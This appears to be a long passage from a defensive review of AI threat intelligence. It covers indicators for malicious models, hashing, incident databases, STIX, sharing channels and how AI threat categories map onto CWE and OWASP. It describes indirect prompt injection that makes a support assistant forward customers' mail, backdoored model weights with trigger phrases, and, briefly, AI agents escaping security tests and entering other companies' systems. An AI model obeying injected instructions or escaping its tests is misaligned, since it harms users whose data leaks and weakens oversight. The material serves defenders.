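|---|---|---|
| Model file | The file's hash; the name of the repository or account it came from | Established |
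| Code hidden in a model file | The internet address it contacts | Established |
| Model parameters | Unusual values that suggest tampering | Proposed |
| Training script | The hash of a known malicious version | Established for software in general |
| Training script | A suspicious change that matches no known version | Proposed |
| Dataset | An unusual pattern, such as a rare phrase that always comes with the same answer | Proposed |
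| Email or retrieved document | The sender's address, or the address where stolen data would go | Established |
| Email or retrieved document | The wording of the injected instructions | Proposed |

The established indicators for models come from malicious files on Hugging Face. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four hashes that ReversingLabs published for files in two repositories, along with an IP address. The hashes cover one model in PyTorch's format and one pickle file from each repository. Pickle is a Python format that can run code when a program opens it.

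Even these simple indicators can fail to match an inventory. ReversingLabs' hashes use SHA-1, an older method, while the company's inventory lists a SHA-256 hash for its model, so the two can't match even if they describe the same file. To compare them, the company would have to find the file on its server and compute its SHA-1 hash. SHA-1 is also a poor choice for new indicators because researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

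IP addresses are weaker evidence than hashes. The security firm NSFOCUS investigated four addresses connected with nine malicious models from a single Hugging Face account. Its records showed no earlier attacks from two of the addresses, which belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea, so the models may have been somebody's experiment. The latest recorded attacks from the other two were in 2019 and 2022. An address can also pass to a new, innocent user, so a company that blocks it for years could end up blocking a university.

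Krawczyk and colleagues name suspicious model weights, unusual dataset patterns and modified training scripts as indicators that still need definitions, and leave their design and testing to future work. A change that is suspicious in one company may not be useful to another. If an engineer finds an unexplained edit in the support assistant's fine-tuning script, the company should investigate, but a second company has a different script and nothing to compare the edit with. The evidence becomes worth sharing if the edit downloads a file from an address that the attacker may use again.

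Dataset patterns are more promising, because one poisoned public dataset can reach many companies. A victim could publish the phrase that triggers a backdoor, and others could search their data for it. But anyone who reads the warning could use the phrase against companies that still run the affected model. Sharing the phrase privately at first would reduce that risk, though fewer defenders would get it.

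The review lists public datasets of prompt injections, most of them rated by the security firm HiddenLayer. The firm recommended four of the 11 it rated. One of the five it advised against, HackAPrompt, has 602,000 samples but no labels showing which are attacks. These datasets can help a company train or test a filter, but a match with one of them is weak evidence of who is behind an email or whether it belongs to a wider campaign.

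When an email tells a support assistant to forward other people's mail, the destination address is a better indicator to share than the wording of the instructions. The attacker can reword the instructions in seconds, but the mail has to go to an address the attacker controls. Other companies can search their outgoing mail for that address with software they already have.

### Why exact hashes fail, and what might replace them

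Changing a single parameter in a malicious copy of helper-8b gives the file a completely different hash. An attacker can therefore get past a list of hashes by making a trivial change and uploading the file again. Users who compress or fine-tune the copy also change its hash, so they can get it past the list by accident.

Similarity hashing, which GrizzlyBay uses on compiled programs, gives similar objects similar codes. In one version, deep hashing, a program extracts features of a model, such as its architecture, patterns in its parameters or how it splits text into pieces. A neural network then turns these features into a short code of ones and zeros. To compare two models, the program counts the positions where their codes differ (the Hamming distance).

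The codes below are invented, and a real code would be much longer.

| Model | Code | Distance from the malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Known malicious model | 10110010 | 0 |
| Slightly altered copy | 10110110 | 1 |
| Unrelated model | 11011011 | 4 |

If the scanner flagged everything within a distance of 2, it would catch the altered copy and pass the unrelated model, but eight bits are too few to do this reliably. Of the 256 possible codes, 37 are within that distance, so if the codes of unrelated models were random, about one unrelated model in seven would be flagged by chance. With 64 bits and a limit of 16, about one in 26,000 would be flagged, which is still roughly 39 false matches for every million models on a public site.

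Two other methods, TLSH and LZJD, come from the study of malware and compute similar digests for files that have many stretches in common. They might work well for malicious code inside a model file, because attackers often reuse such code. They would probably work badly for a model compressed by storing each parameter with less precision, because this changes nearly every byte. A method based on the model's architecture would be more likely to work in that case.

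Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that deep and fuzzy hashing can detect previously unseen malicious models if they resemble known ones, but none of the tests they cite measured how many malicious AI models a method detects or how many harmless ones it flags. The tests of TLSH and similar digests used ordinary malware, and a test that combined several fuzzy hashes used Windows programs. The work on semantic consistency hashing, which is meant to keep hash codes stable when the input changes slightly, appeared at an image processing conference.

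Similarity hashing is probably better suited to finding related models than to identifying which of them have a backdoor. An attacker who adds a backdoor to helper-8b may change the model only slightly, leaving it very similar to the clean original and to the thousands of harmless copies that other people have made from that original. A similarity hash strict enough to separate the backdoored version from these models would miss altered copies of the backdoored version, while a looser one would also flag the original and its harmless copies.

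### Incidents without technical traces

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects a different kind of evidence. As of March 2026 it held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to figures that Krawczyk and colleagues took from an MIT tracker. Each incident has about four reports on average, so readers can compare accounts. The incidents include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that contributed to a sudden market crash, and a wrongful arrest that involved facial recognition.

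Nearly every entry has the same core fields:

- an identifier and a title
- a description and an approximate date
- the organisation that allegedly deployed the system
- the people or groups who suffered harm, or nearly did
- the AI system involved

Editors can add labels from several classification schemes. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the harm and the sector where it happened. CSET counts an event as AI harm only if it has four elements: someone who suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The last element excludes a crash caused by a burst tyre, even if the car had AI on board.

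Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), is for finding the technical cause of a failure. An annotator records what the system was for (such as identifying people), which AI method it used, and what probably made it fail. News reports often leave out these details, so GMF lets annotators state how confident they are in a label and attach the passage that supports it. Later in the review, Krawczyk and colleagues also describe GMF as a record of what an adversary wanted to achieve. This is misleading because the goals in GMF are the AI system's, and many of the failures involve no adversary.

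These labels would make the database far more useful to defenders, but most reports don't have them. An analyst who filters by failure cause will see only the labelled incidents, and could easily conclude that a cause is rare because few reports are labelled with it. The core fields also have no place for a model's hash, a software version or an attack technique. If an outsider made the support assistant leak customers' mail, other companies might learn from an entry that such leaks happen and whom they hurt, but the entry would not normally help them find the same attacker's email in their own systems.

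### How STIX carries an indicator

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), the format in which MITRE publishes ATT&CK, represents each item as an object and connects objects with relationships. An indicator object contains a pattern to search for, and an attack-pattern object describes a technique. A relationship object can record that finding the pattern suggests the technique was used.

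The example below describes a malicious copy of the support assistant's model and uses the invented hash from the company's inventory. It leaves out the creation and modification times that each object needs.

```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--5d0f3a7c-91be-4c26-a84d-7e2b6f1c9a03",
  "objects": [
    {
      "type": "indicator",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "indicator--3f2b8c1e-7d4a-4e59-9b06-1c8e5a7f2d34",
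      "name": "Malicious copy of helper-8b-4bit",
      "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '3b7e1f0a9c5d2e8846b1d07fa2c93e5518f6a4dc70b92e1385cf64a7de01b92c']",
      "pattern_type": "stix",
      "valid_from": "2026-11-20T09:00:00Z"
    },
    {
      "type": "attack-pattern",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "attack-pattern--8a1d6e42-5b3c-4f7a-a2e9-6d0c4b9f1e75",
      "name": "AI supply chain compromise through a model"
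    },
    {
      "type": "relationship",
      "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "relationship--c5e7f903-2a68-4b1d-8f34-9e7a0d5c6b12",
      "relationship_type": "indicates",
      "source_ref": "indicator--3f2b8c1e-7d4a-4e59-9b06-1c8e5a7f2d34",
      "target_ref": "attack-pattern--8a1d6e42-5b3c-4f7a-a2e9-6d0c4b9f1e75"
    }
  ]
}
```

A company that receives this file can search its servers for the hash and look up the technique if it finds a match. The indicator could point directly to an ATLAS entry. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that MITRE has expressed the ATLAS matrix in STIX 2.1 and combined it with the ATT&CK data.

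STIX 2.1 has no object for a model or a dataset, so it treats a model as a file. It has no standard field for a model's architecture, its training data or the model it was modified from. Organisations can define extensions for these, but an extension helps only if the recipient's software supports it. STIX can carry a TLSH digest, but its pattern language cannot express a search for all files within a certain distance of that digest. To run similarity searches, organisations would have to agree outside STIX on what distance counts as a match.

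### Where a company can send its evidence

Colter and colleagues describe AI Incident Sharing, a channel that MITRE opened in September 2024 for reports of incidents in working AI systems. Fifteen organisations took part in the project. A report can cover the affected AI components, the attacker and how the victim detected the attack. The format builds on STIX. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. This restriction may make victims more willing to report, while leaving out small companies outside the group. MITRE was still improving the reporting process in 2026.

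The ShadowRay attacks show why it helps to share evidence of attacks as well as records of flaws. Colter and colleagues explain that security scans didn't cover the missing authorisation check in Ray because people disputed whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Attackers exploited the missing check for seven months, and one estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines at almost $1 billion. A victim could have described what the attackers did on its servers without waiting for the dispute to end.

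The US government has several efforts under way, most of them unfinished or aimed at something else. CISA's January 2025 AI playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some of the legal risks of sharing. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the law was close to expiring in mid-November 2026. Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew it for ten years, according to Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026). If it lapses, companies could still follow the playbook, but their lawyers would have good reason to advise against it.

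Companies in one sector exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC and, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026 a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A separate organisation also calls itself AI-ISAC and announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), so a company that finds an "AI-ISAC" online should check which one it is.

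A new centre may not be necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres. IT-ISAC is one of them, so it has an interest in that answer, but the argument is sensible for attacks like those on LiteLLM, which look like any other software attack. It is less convincing for poisoned models, since a bank and a hospital may download the same file but belong to different centres.

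*US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a newer federal group that shares software flaws found by AI. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House announced another group, the "Super Intelligence Force", in October, and that its public plans leave out CISA. In November, the force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI. Neither group is mainly for reporting attacks on AI systems.

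Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduces the most detailed plan, an industry proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include NVIDIA, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and it followed cases in which AI agents escaped security tests and entered other companies' systems. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also report certain near misses. An initial confidential report would be due within four business days, a preliminary public one within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

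SAFE members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and a trace of the agent's actions, which is the right evidence for an attack in which every component worked as designed. The security specialist Jacob Krell points out in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that agent failures often leave no signature to match and no fix to deploy. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because companies otherwise never publish them.

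The same evidence is risky to share because a trace of the hijacked support assistant would contain customers' mail and perhaps working passwords. Someone would have to remove these without destroying the part that explains the attack. SAFE also has no formal legal protection for companies that report. An NVIDIA executive told Axios that the proposal had met very little resistance, but it is easy for companies to support because it doesn't yet oblige them to disclose anything. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

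Having many channels also creates a problem, because each has its own form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found unclear scope, incompatible categories and little coordination. In response, it presents a tool that turns one submission into a machine-readable report for several recipients. The tool has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. The tool's reports are in JSON-LD format, so a program would have to convert them before a STIX-based system could read them.

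The table shows where the support assistant's company could send evidence of two attacks.

| Channel | Latest known status | Email with hidden instructions | Malicious model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Open since September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA's AI playbook | Voluntary; the law behind it was near expiry in November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Federal AI-ISAC | In development in February 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
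| White House coordination group | Announced in July 2026 | No | No |
| SAFE | Draft, open for comment | If it takes effect, and confidential data leaked | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| FLARE-AI | Demo since July 2026 | Limited delivery | Limited delivery |

The company should also report the model file to Hugging Face, which can remove it before anyone else downloads it. Companies that already have a copy would still need the hash.

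## How well do AI threat categories fit existing security standards?

When an email hijacks the support assistant, the network monitoring team may file the incident by ATT&CK technique, a software vendor's advisory needs a CWE number, and an auditor may ask which OWASP risk it belongs to. A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. A good one would let the company classify the incident once and look up its categories in the other schemes.

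Suppose A is the set of incidents in one category, and B is the set of incidents in a category from another scheme. The sets may be identical, one may contain the other, they may partly overlap, or they may have nothing in common. A program can safely replace label A with label B only if B contains everything in A. Otherwise, someone has to look at the incident.

### One attack in six schemes

The crosswalk below starts from indirect prompt injection.

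| Scheme | Closest entry | Compared with indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | The same |
| ATT&CK v20 | Prompt injection | Probably broader |
| NIST's 2025 index | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | The same |
| OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications | LLM01, prompt injection | Broader |
| OWASP's list for agents | ASI01, agent goal hijacking | Overlaps |
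| CWE 5.0 | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | A weakness that can make it possible |

ATLAS and NIST match well because both describe the attack and separate its indirect form from its direct form. OWASP's LLM01 also includes hostile instructions that a user types into the chat.

Prompt injection only partly matches ASI01. A summary by Brownpipe lists several ways to hijack an agent's goals, including indirect prompt injection, deceptive tool results and poisoned data. False stock figures that contain no instructions could make a purchasing agent order from the wrong supplier. Conversely, a hidden instruction that only changes the tone of the support assistant's reply is prompt injection but hardly takes over the assistant's goals.

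CWE-1427 describes a weakness rather than an attack, so comparing sets of incidents doesn't work for it. One attack can exploit several weaknesses, and one weakness can allow several attacks.

The incident with the forwarded mail also has several parts, and each leads to different entries.

| Part of the incident | Attack or risk | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the email acts as an instruction | AML.T0051.001; NISTAML.015; LLM01 | CWE-1427, or another entry |
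| The assistant may forward mail without approval | LLM03, excessive agency; nothing in NIST's index | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges |
| Customers' mail leaves the company | AML.T0086, exfiltration through an agent's tool; NISTAML.039; LLM02; ASI02 | None, because this is a consequence |

A company that had to choose one row would probably choose the first because the attack has a familiar name, but the second is more useful for fixing the problem.

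Some links between standards are incomplete. D3FEND, MITRE's map of defensive techniques, has a page for CWE-1426, CWE's output-validation weakness, but the page lists no related attacks or countermeasures. The CWE entry does recommend several measures, such as giving the model's output no special privileges and having a separate component monitor it. MITRE calls the D3FEND page experimental, so a program that treats the empty result as "no known defence" would be wrong.

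Chaining two crosswalks is also risky. Prompt injection overlaps with sensitive information disclosure, because an injected instruction can leak mail. Sensitive information disclosure overlaps with SQL injection, because the attackers who targeted LiteLLM wanted stored keys. A program that followed both links would treat prompt injection and SQL injection as related, although the incidents behind the links share no fix.

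### Why the categories don't match

Many mismatches begin when people name an attack as if it were a weakness. CWE writes in its notes for version 4.20 that attacks on AI are still hard to tell apart from the weaknesses behind them, despite many discussions in its AI working group. According to the entry for CWE-1426, this is because early research on a new technology usually focuses on attacks, their effects and ways to limit them, and few public reports contain enough detail to find the mistakes they have in common.

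In the same entry, CWE warns analysts to be careful about using CWE-1426 for prompt injection, which it describes as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". For example, GCVE's database lists CVE-2025-31363, a flaw in the workplace messaging software Mattermost, under CWE-1426. But according to its record, the flaw was that Mattermost failed to restrict which internet domains the language model could contact. A logged-in user could therefore use prompt injection to extract data from a server that the victim could reach.

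CWE-918, in which a server fetches an address without checking that it is an expected destination, looks like a closer match than the label. The label suggests that Mattermost should have checked the model's answers more carefully, but the description points to a simpler fix, a list of permitted domains, which would limit the theft however the attacker worded the prompt.

CWE also compares many prompt injections with "second-order" SQL injection, in which hostile text passes through one part of a system before it does damage in another. If the support assistant's ticket tool put the model's answer directly into a database query, an attacker could hide SQL in a message, the model could repeat it, and the database would run it. Even though the attack went through the model, the fix would be the one LiteLLM's maintainers used, which was to pass the text to the database as a separate value.

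Other mismatches come from different levels of detail. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) sorts weaknesses partly by how many aspects they specify, such as the behaviour, the resource and the programming language. A "class" usually specifies one or two, a "base" two or three, and a "variant" three to five. Because these ranges overlap, the number of aspects doesn't always determine the level. CWE-77, command injection, is a class, while CWE-1427 is a base and applies only to prompts for language models.

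The gap between CWE and OWASP is much wider. OWASP's supply chain entry covers both the SQL injection in LiteLLM and a downloaded model with a backdoor. CWE has a specific entry for SQL injection, CWE-89, but no AI-specific entry for a backdoored model. A crosswalk from OWASP to CWE would therefore need a long list of CWE entries for this one risk and still wouldn't cover the backdoor.

Categories can overlap even within one scheme. CWE divides its AI-related weaknesses into those that apply only to AI and general ones that often appear in products without AI. A weakness can't be both, but CWE's list for version 4.20 puts CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both groups. The first group has four weaknesses and the second has 16, but only 17 of these are different. Anyone who adds up the vulnerabilities in each group will count some of them twice.

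Finally, schemes change at different times. CWE-1426 cites OWASP's "LLM02: Insecure Output Handling" from 2024, but in OWASP's 2026 list, LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling is tenth. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 but means unbounded consumption in 2026. If an old report cites only "LLM06", anyone who looks up that number in the current list will find the wrong category, so a crosswalk has to store the edition with every OWASP number.

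Updating one side of a crosswalk doesn't update the other. For example, MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)* maps CWE entries to OWASP's separate list for web applications. The version in CWE 4.20 (April 2026) uses the first release candidate of that list, a draft OWASP published for comment.

### Why one study made its own categories

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems when they tried to use CWE for a new kind of AI application. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* covers software built on System One models, which return a decision with a probability instead of free text. An application might use such a model to decide whether a message is spam or whether an agent may carry out an action. The first public model of this type, Jev, came out on September 15, 2026.

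The researchers searched GitHub until November 26 and found 523 applications that used these models. They then collected security advisories and issue reports and kept those that showed a concrete weakness in code related to the models, which gave 1,359 vulnerabilities. They found no relevant CVE records, possibly because the applications were so new. Most of the vulnerabilities had no published CWE number, so the researchers assigned the numbers themselves wherever they knew enough about the cause, and ended up with 135 different CWE entries.

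They decided not to use those entries as their vulnerability types, for four reasons:

- **Some entries were too broad.** CWE-863, incorrect authorization, covered an application whose list of exceptions let actions skip a required check by the model. It also covered an application that accepted the model's verdict where a person was supposed to give approval.
- **Some entries separated similar mistakes.** Failing to check that the model's answer has the right type is CWE-1287, while failing to check that its probabilities add up to one is CWE-1288. Both are failures to validate the model's response.
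- **Some entries contained others.** CWE-313, storing sensitive information unencrypted in a file or on disk, is a special case of CWE-312, storing it unencrypted anywhere.
- **Some reports gave too little information** about the cause to choose any entry reliably.

Li and colleagues instead defined 17 vulnerability types by how the application failed and which security function the failure affected. They gave each vulnerability one main type and kept the CWE numbers as additional labels. "Improper model response validation", for example, covers both the type check and the probability check.

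This was a sensible choice for the study, because a category's total doesn't help a developer much if half the cases need one repair and half need another. The support assistant's company would also want to separate the two kinds of CWE-863. A badly written list of exceptions is a programming error, but a manager may have deliberately decided to let a model approve outgoing mail instead of a member of staff.

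The drawback is that nobody can directly compare the 17 totals with another study's. Giving each vulnerability a single main type can also hide a second mistake that the attack needs. Keeping the CWE numbers reduces both problems, but only for vulnerabilities that have them. The fourth reason isn't really an argument against CWE either, because a missing explanation of the cause makes classification harder in any scheme based on causes.

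The researchers found 523 applications and also report vulnerabilities from 523 repositories, which would mean that every application had at least one vulnerability. That is possible for hastily written software, but it would be surprising. The second figure may instead be the number of applications they searched.

### Is an AI system just software?

These disagreements reflect a dispute about whether AI needs its own security categories. Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023) that AI is a type of software system. They accepted that fooling an image classifier differs in practice from sending bad input to an ordinary program, but considered the two similar in concept. On this view, existing CVE identifiers, inventories and secure design practices should cover AI too. MITRE's *General Software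 Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* lists a later conference talk by Spring, *AI Systems Are Software Systems*, in its references.

The opposing view is that behaviour learned from data is different enough to need its own treatment. OWASP's page for its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* describes AI systems as opaque and liable to change silently through retraining or differently worded prompts, and calls them "a moving target rather than a fixed asset". OWASP uses this to justify a separate scoring method, but the same argument could support separate threat categories.

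The fact that models change is the weaker part of that argument, because providers of ordinary cloud software also change it without telling their customers. Opacity is a better reason, because a programmer can find the line in LiteLLM that put a caller's key into a database query, but nobody can identify the parameter that makes a model follow instructions in an email.

The table applies the general software categories to six problems with the support assistant.

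| Problem | General software category | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends SQL in place of a key | CWE-89 | Nothing |
| A model file runs hidden code when it loads | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data | Nothing that affects the repair |
| An email makes the assistant forward mail | CWE-250, for the unnecessary permission | Why the model follows the email |
| An employee adds a false refund policy | CWE-862, missing authorization, if the index never checks who may add documents | False documents from people who have permission |
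| The model has a backdoor in its weights | No good match | The trigger, and the training that created the backdoor |
| Odd wording makes the model rate any ticket as urgent | No good match | Which inputs mislead the model, and how often |

The software view works well for the first four problems. Even for the hijacked email, the general category identifies the mistake that the company can correct most easily. A special category for "models that follow hostile instructions" would describe the attack better, but it might lead the team to look for a fix that only the model's developer can make.

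The last two problems are different because changing the surrounding code doesn't remove the fault. The company has to replace or retrain the model, or have someone check its decisions. Of CWE's four AI-specific entries, CWE-1039 covers misleading inputs and could apply to the tickets, but none describes a backdoor in a model's weights.

Both views can apply to the same flaw. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces a November 2026 record for Kiro Web, a hosted coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). An attacker might be able to run commands in a user's development environment if the agent repeated the attacker's specially written content to the user. The record classifies the flaw under both CWE-78, which covers operating-system commands, and CWE-1427, which covers prompts.

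It also limits the danger to agents running particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The same product was apparently safer with other models, so exposure depended partly on the models' learned behaviour, which a description of the code alone would have left out. AWS still fixed the flaw on its side, as it would make any other change to its service, and customers didn't have to do anything.

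Li and colleagues' totals offer some support for the software view. Nine of their 17 types concern problems such as leaked data, weak authentication, missing limits on resources and unsafe file access. These account for 821 of the 1,359 vulnerabilities, or about 60 per cent, while "prompt and evidence trust boundary violations" account for only 35. However, the researchers kept only reports with a concrete weakness in the code, so they were unlikely to count a model that had simply learned to make bad decisions. The totals therefore show that applications built on models have plenty of ordinary software flaws, but they can't show how common bad decisions that models have learned to make are.

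A new category seems worth adding when it would lead someone to a different fix. By that test, CWE needs an entry for backdoors in model weights much more than further names for prompt injection. Describing poisoned data separately from missing access checks would also help, because access checks don't stop a trusted supplier from sending false data.

### What CWE 5.0 changes

CWE 5.0's new data structure, Schema 8.0, could reduce some of these mismatches. In a September preview, CWE described three additions that matter most for AI.

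Dimensions record which aspects of a weakness an entry covers, such as a behaviour, a resource or a technology. Earlier versions used these aspects to explain the levels of detail but had no separate field for them. A file of test entries from MITRE (2026) shows how the new field might work. In a mock entry for improper access control, the type of behaviour is "Access Control" and its property is "Improper". A link between two entries can also include the dimensions they differ in.

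CWE-77 and CWE-1427 both involve a failure to neutralise outside input, but CWE-77 concerns commands in general and CWE-1427 concerns prompts. If CWE entries had dimensions such as behaviour and resource, a program could find every weakness with the same behaviour and sort the results by resource. It could also group CWE-1287 and CWE-1288, which Li and colleagues had to combine by hand. Dimensions wouldn't separate the two kinds of CWE-863, because both would still have the same number.

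The second addition is a relation called "Overlaps", for the uncommon case in which two entries partly cover the same material. It works in both directions. It wouldn't apply to CWE-312 and CWE-313, because one contains the other. It also wouldn't properly describe the flaw in Kiro Web if the attack exploited one weakness to reach the other, which CWE calls a chain.

The third is a set of life-cycle phases for AI. Older entries had to describe a mistake in training as an "implementation" mistake, a term for mistakes made while writing code.

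The released entry for CWE-1427 shows how much of this CWE has put into practice for prompt injection.

| Feature | What the preview or test file offered | What CWE-1427 contains in version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI phases | Use in causes, detection methods and mitigations | "Training" for one cause; "Prompting" for two detection methods; none for mitigations |
| Dimensions | Use in entries and in the links between them | None |
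| "Overlaps" | A two-way relation between entries | None; the only link is to CWE-77, its parent |
| Marking a name as an attack | A label, "Attack-Focused", for alternative names | None; a sentence describes "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented term |

The phases have improved. In version 4.20, the CWE entry listed inadequate training only under "implementation". Version 5.0 also lists it under "Training", so a program searching for training mistakes can now find this cause. The same search would still miss the advice to train a model to disregard malicious inputs, because the entry lists that mitigation only under "implementation".

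The entry's change history could mislead a company that uses it to decide what to update. For version 5.0, it lists only a change to the examples, apparently the removal of a doubled word, and omits the new phases. A company should therefore compare the entries themselves.

The fields for dimensions and overlaps are empty in CWE-1427, so the new structure doesn't yet define how this weakness relates to neighbouring ones. Other CWE entries may include them. The CWE-1427 entry still warns that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, but it doesn't name the entry to use instead.

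Companies also have to update their software, because schema 8.0 renames CWE's "categories" as "groupings" and a program that looks for the old name will fail. CWE changed the name because people confused categories with classes. MITRE's *SFP Secondary Cluster* page shows both terms, with "Grouping" in its heading and "This category" in its summary. To give users time to update, CWE planned a parallel version, 4.21, that kept the old structure and reduced most of the new information to written notes. A program could display those notes but would have trouble sorting or comparing them.

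Filling the new fields will take people who know both AI and CWE. MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* describes an AI working group that looks for gaps in the CWE list and a newer group that works across software, hardware and AI. One of the newer group's aims is to map vulnerabilities to their root causes more accurately, and the disagreement over prompt injection has been most damaging in that mapping.

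### Four official documents

Laws and standards add another layer, because they mostly set out what an organisation must or should do. The table compares four of them.

| Document | How it divides the subject | Where the hijacked email fits | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly by attack | Not named, but arguably covered | Law; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
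| ETSI EN 304 223 | By security principle and life-cycle stage | Under several principles, including testing and monitoring | European standard, published in January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | By threats specific to AI | As a threat to a system in use | Draft International Standard in 2025 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | By security outcome and area of use | Mainly under securing AI systems | Preliminary draft in December 2025 |

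Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Under the article, technical measures should, where appropriate, address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. Like OWASP, the article mixes attacks and weaknesses, since model flaws are weaknesses.

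Prompt injection isn't on the list. A lawyer could argue that it counts as an input designed to make a model "make a mistake", but a model that follows an instruction in an email may be doing what its training encouraged. The general duty to resist outsiders is a safer basis for covering prompt injection, because it depends on what the attacker achieves rather than the method used. Article 15 normally wouldn't apply to a shop's support assistant, which wouldn't count as high-risk, but it could well apply to a similar assistant that helped a public authority decide who receives benefits.

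The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as employment and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

ETSI, a European standards body, instead organizes its standard by stage of a system's life, with 13 principles spread over design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. For the hijacked email, a company would have to consider the threat during design, test for it before release and monitor the assistant afterwards. One principle calls for documenting data, models and prompts, which would cover the prompt templates missing from the G7's inventory guidance. This arrangement is useful for assigning work, but a team starting from an incident has to read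 several sections to find everything relevant.

ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to NIST's attack taxonomy. It gives guidance on threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and reduce them. Ordinary attacks like the one on LiteLLM mostly fall under the wider family of ISO security standards, so a company that follows only ISO/IEC 27090 would have the same gap in coverage as one that uses only NIST's index. A crosswalk that cites clauses of ISO/IEC 27090 should give the edition, because the text can change between a draft and the final standard.

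The Cyber AI Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use to plan their security. The framework groups desired results under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile applies these functions to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The support assistant belongs mainly in the first area. If the hijacked assistant sends convincing phishing mail to customers, the third area also applies to the companies that receive it, even if they run no AI themselves.
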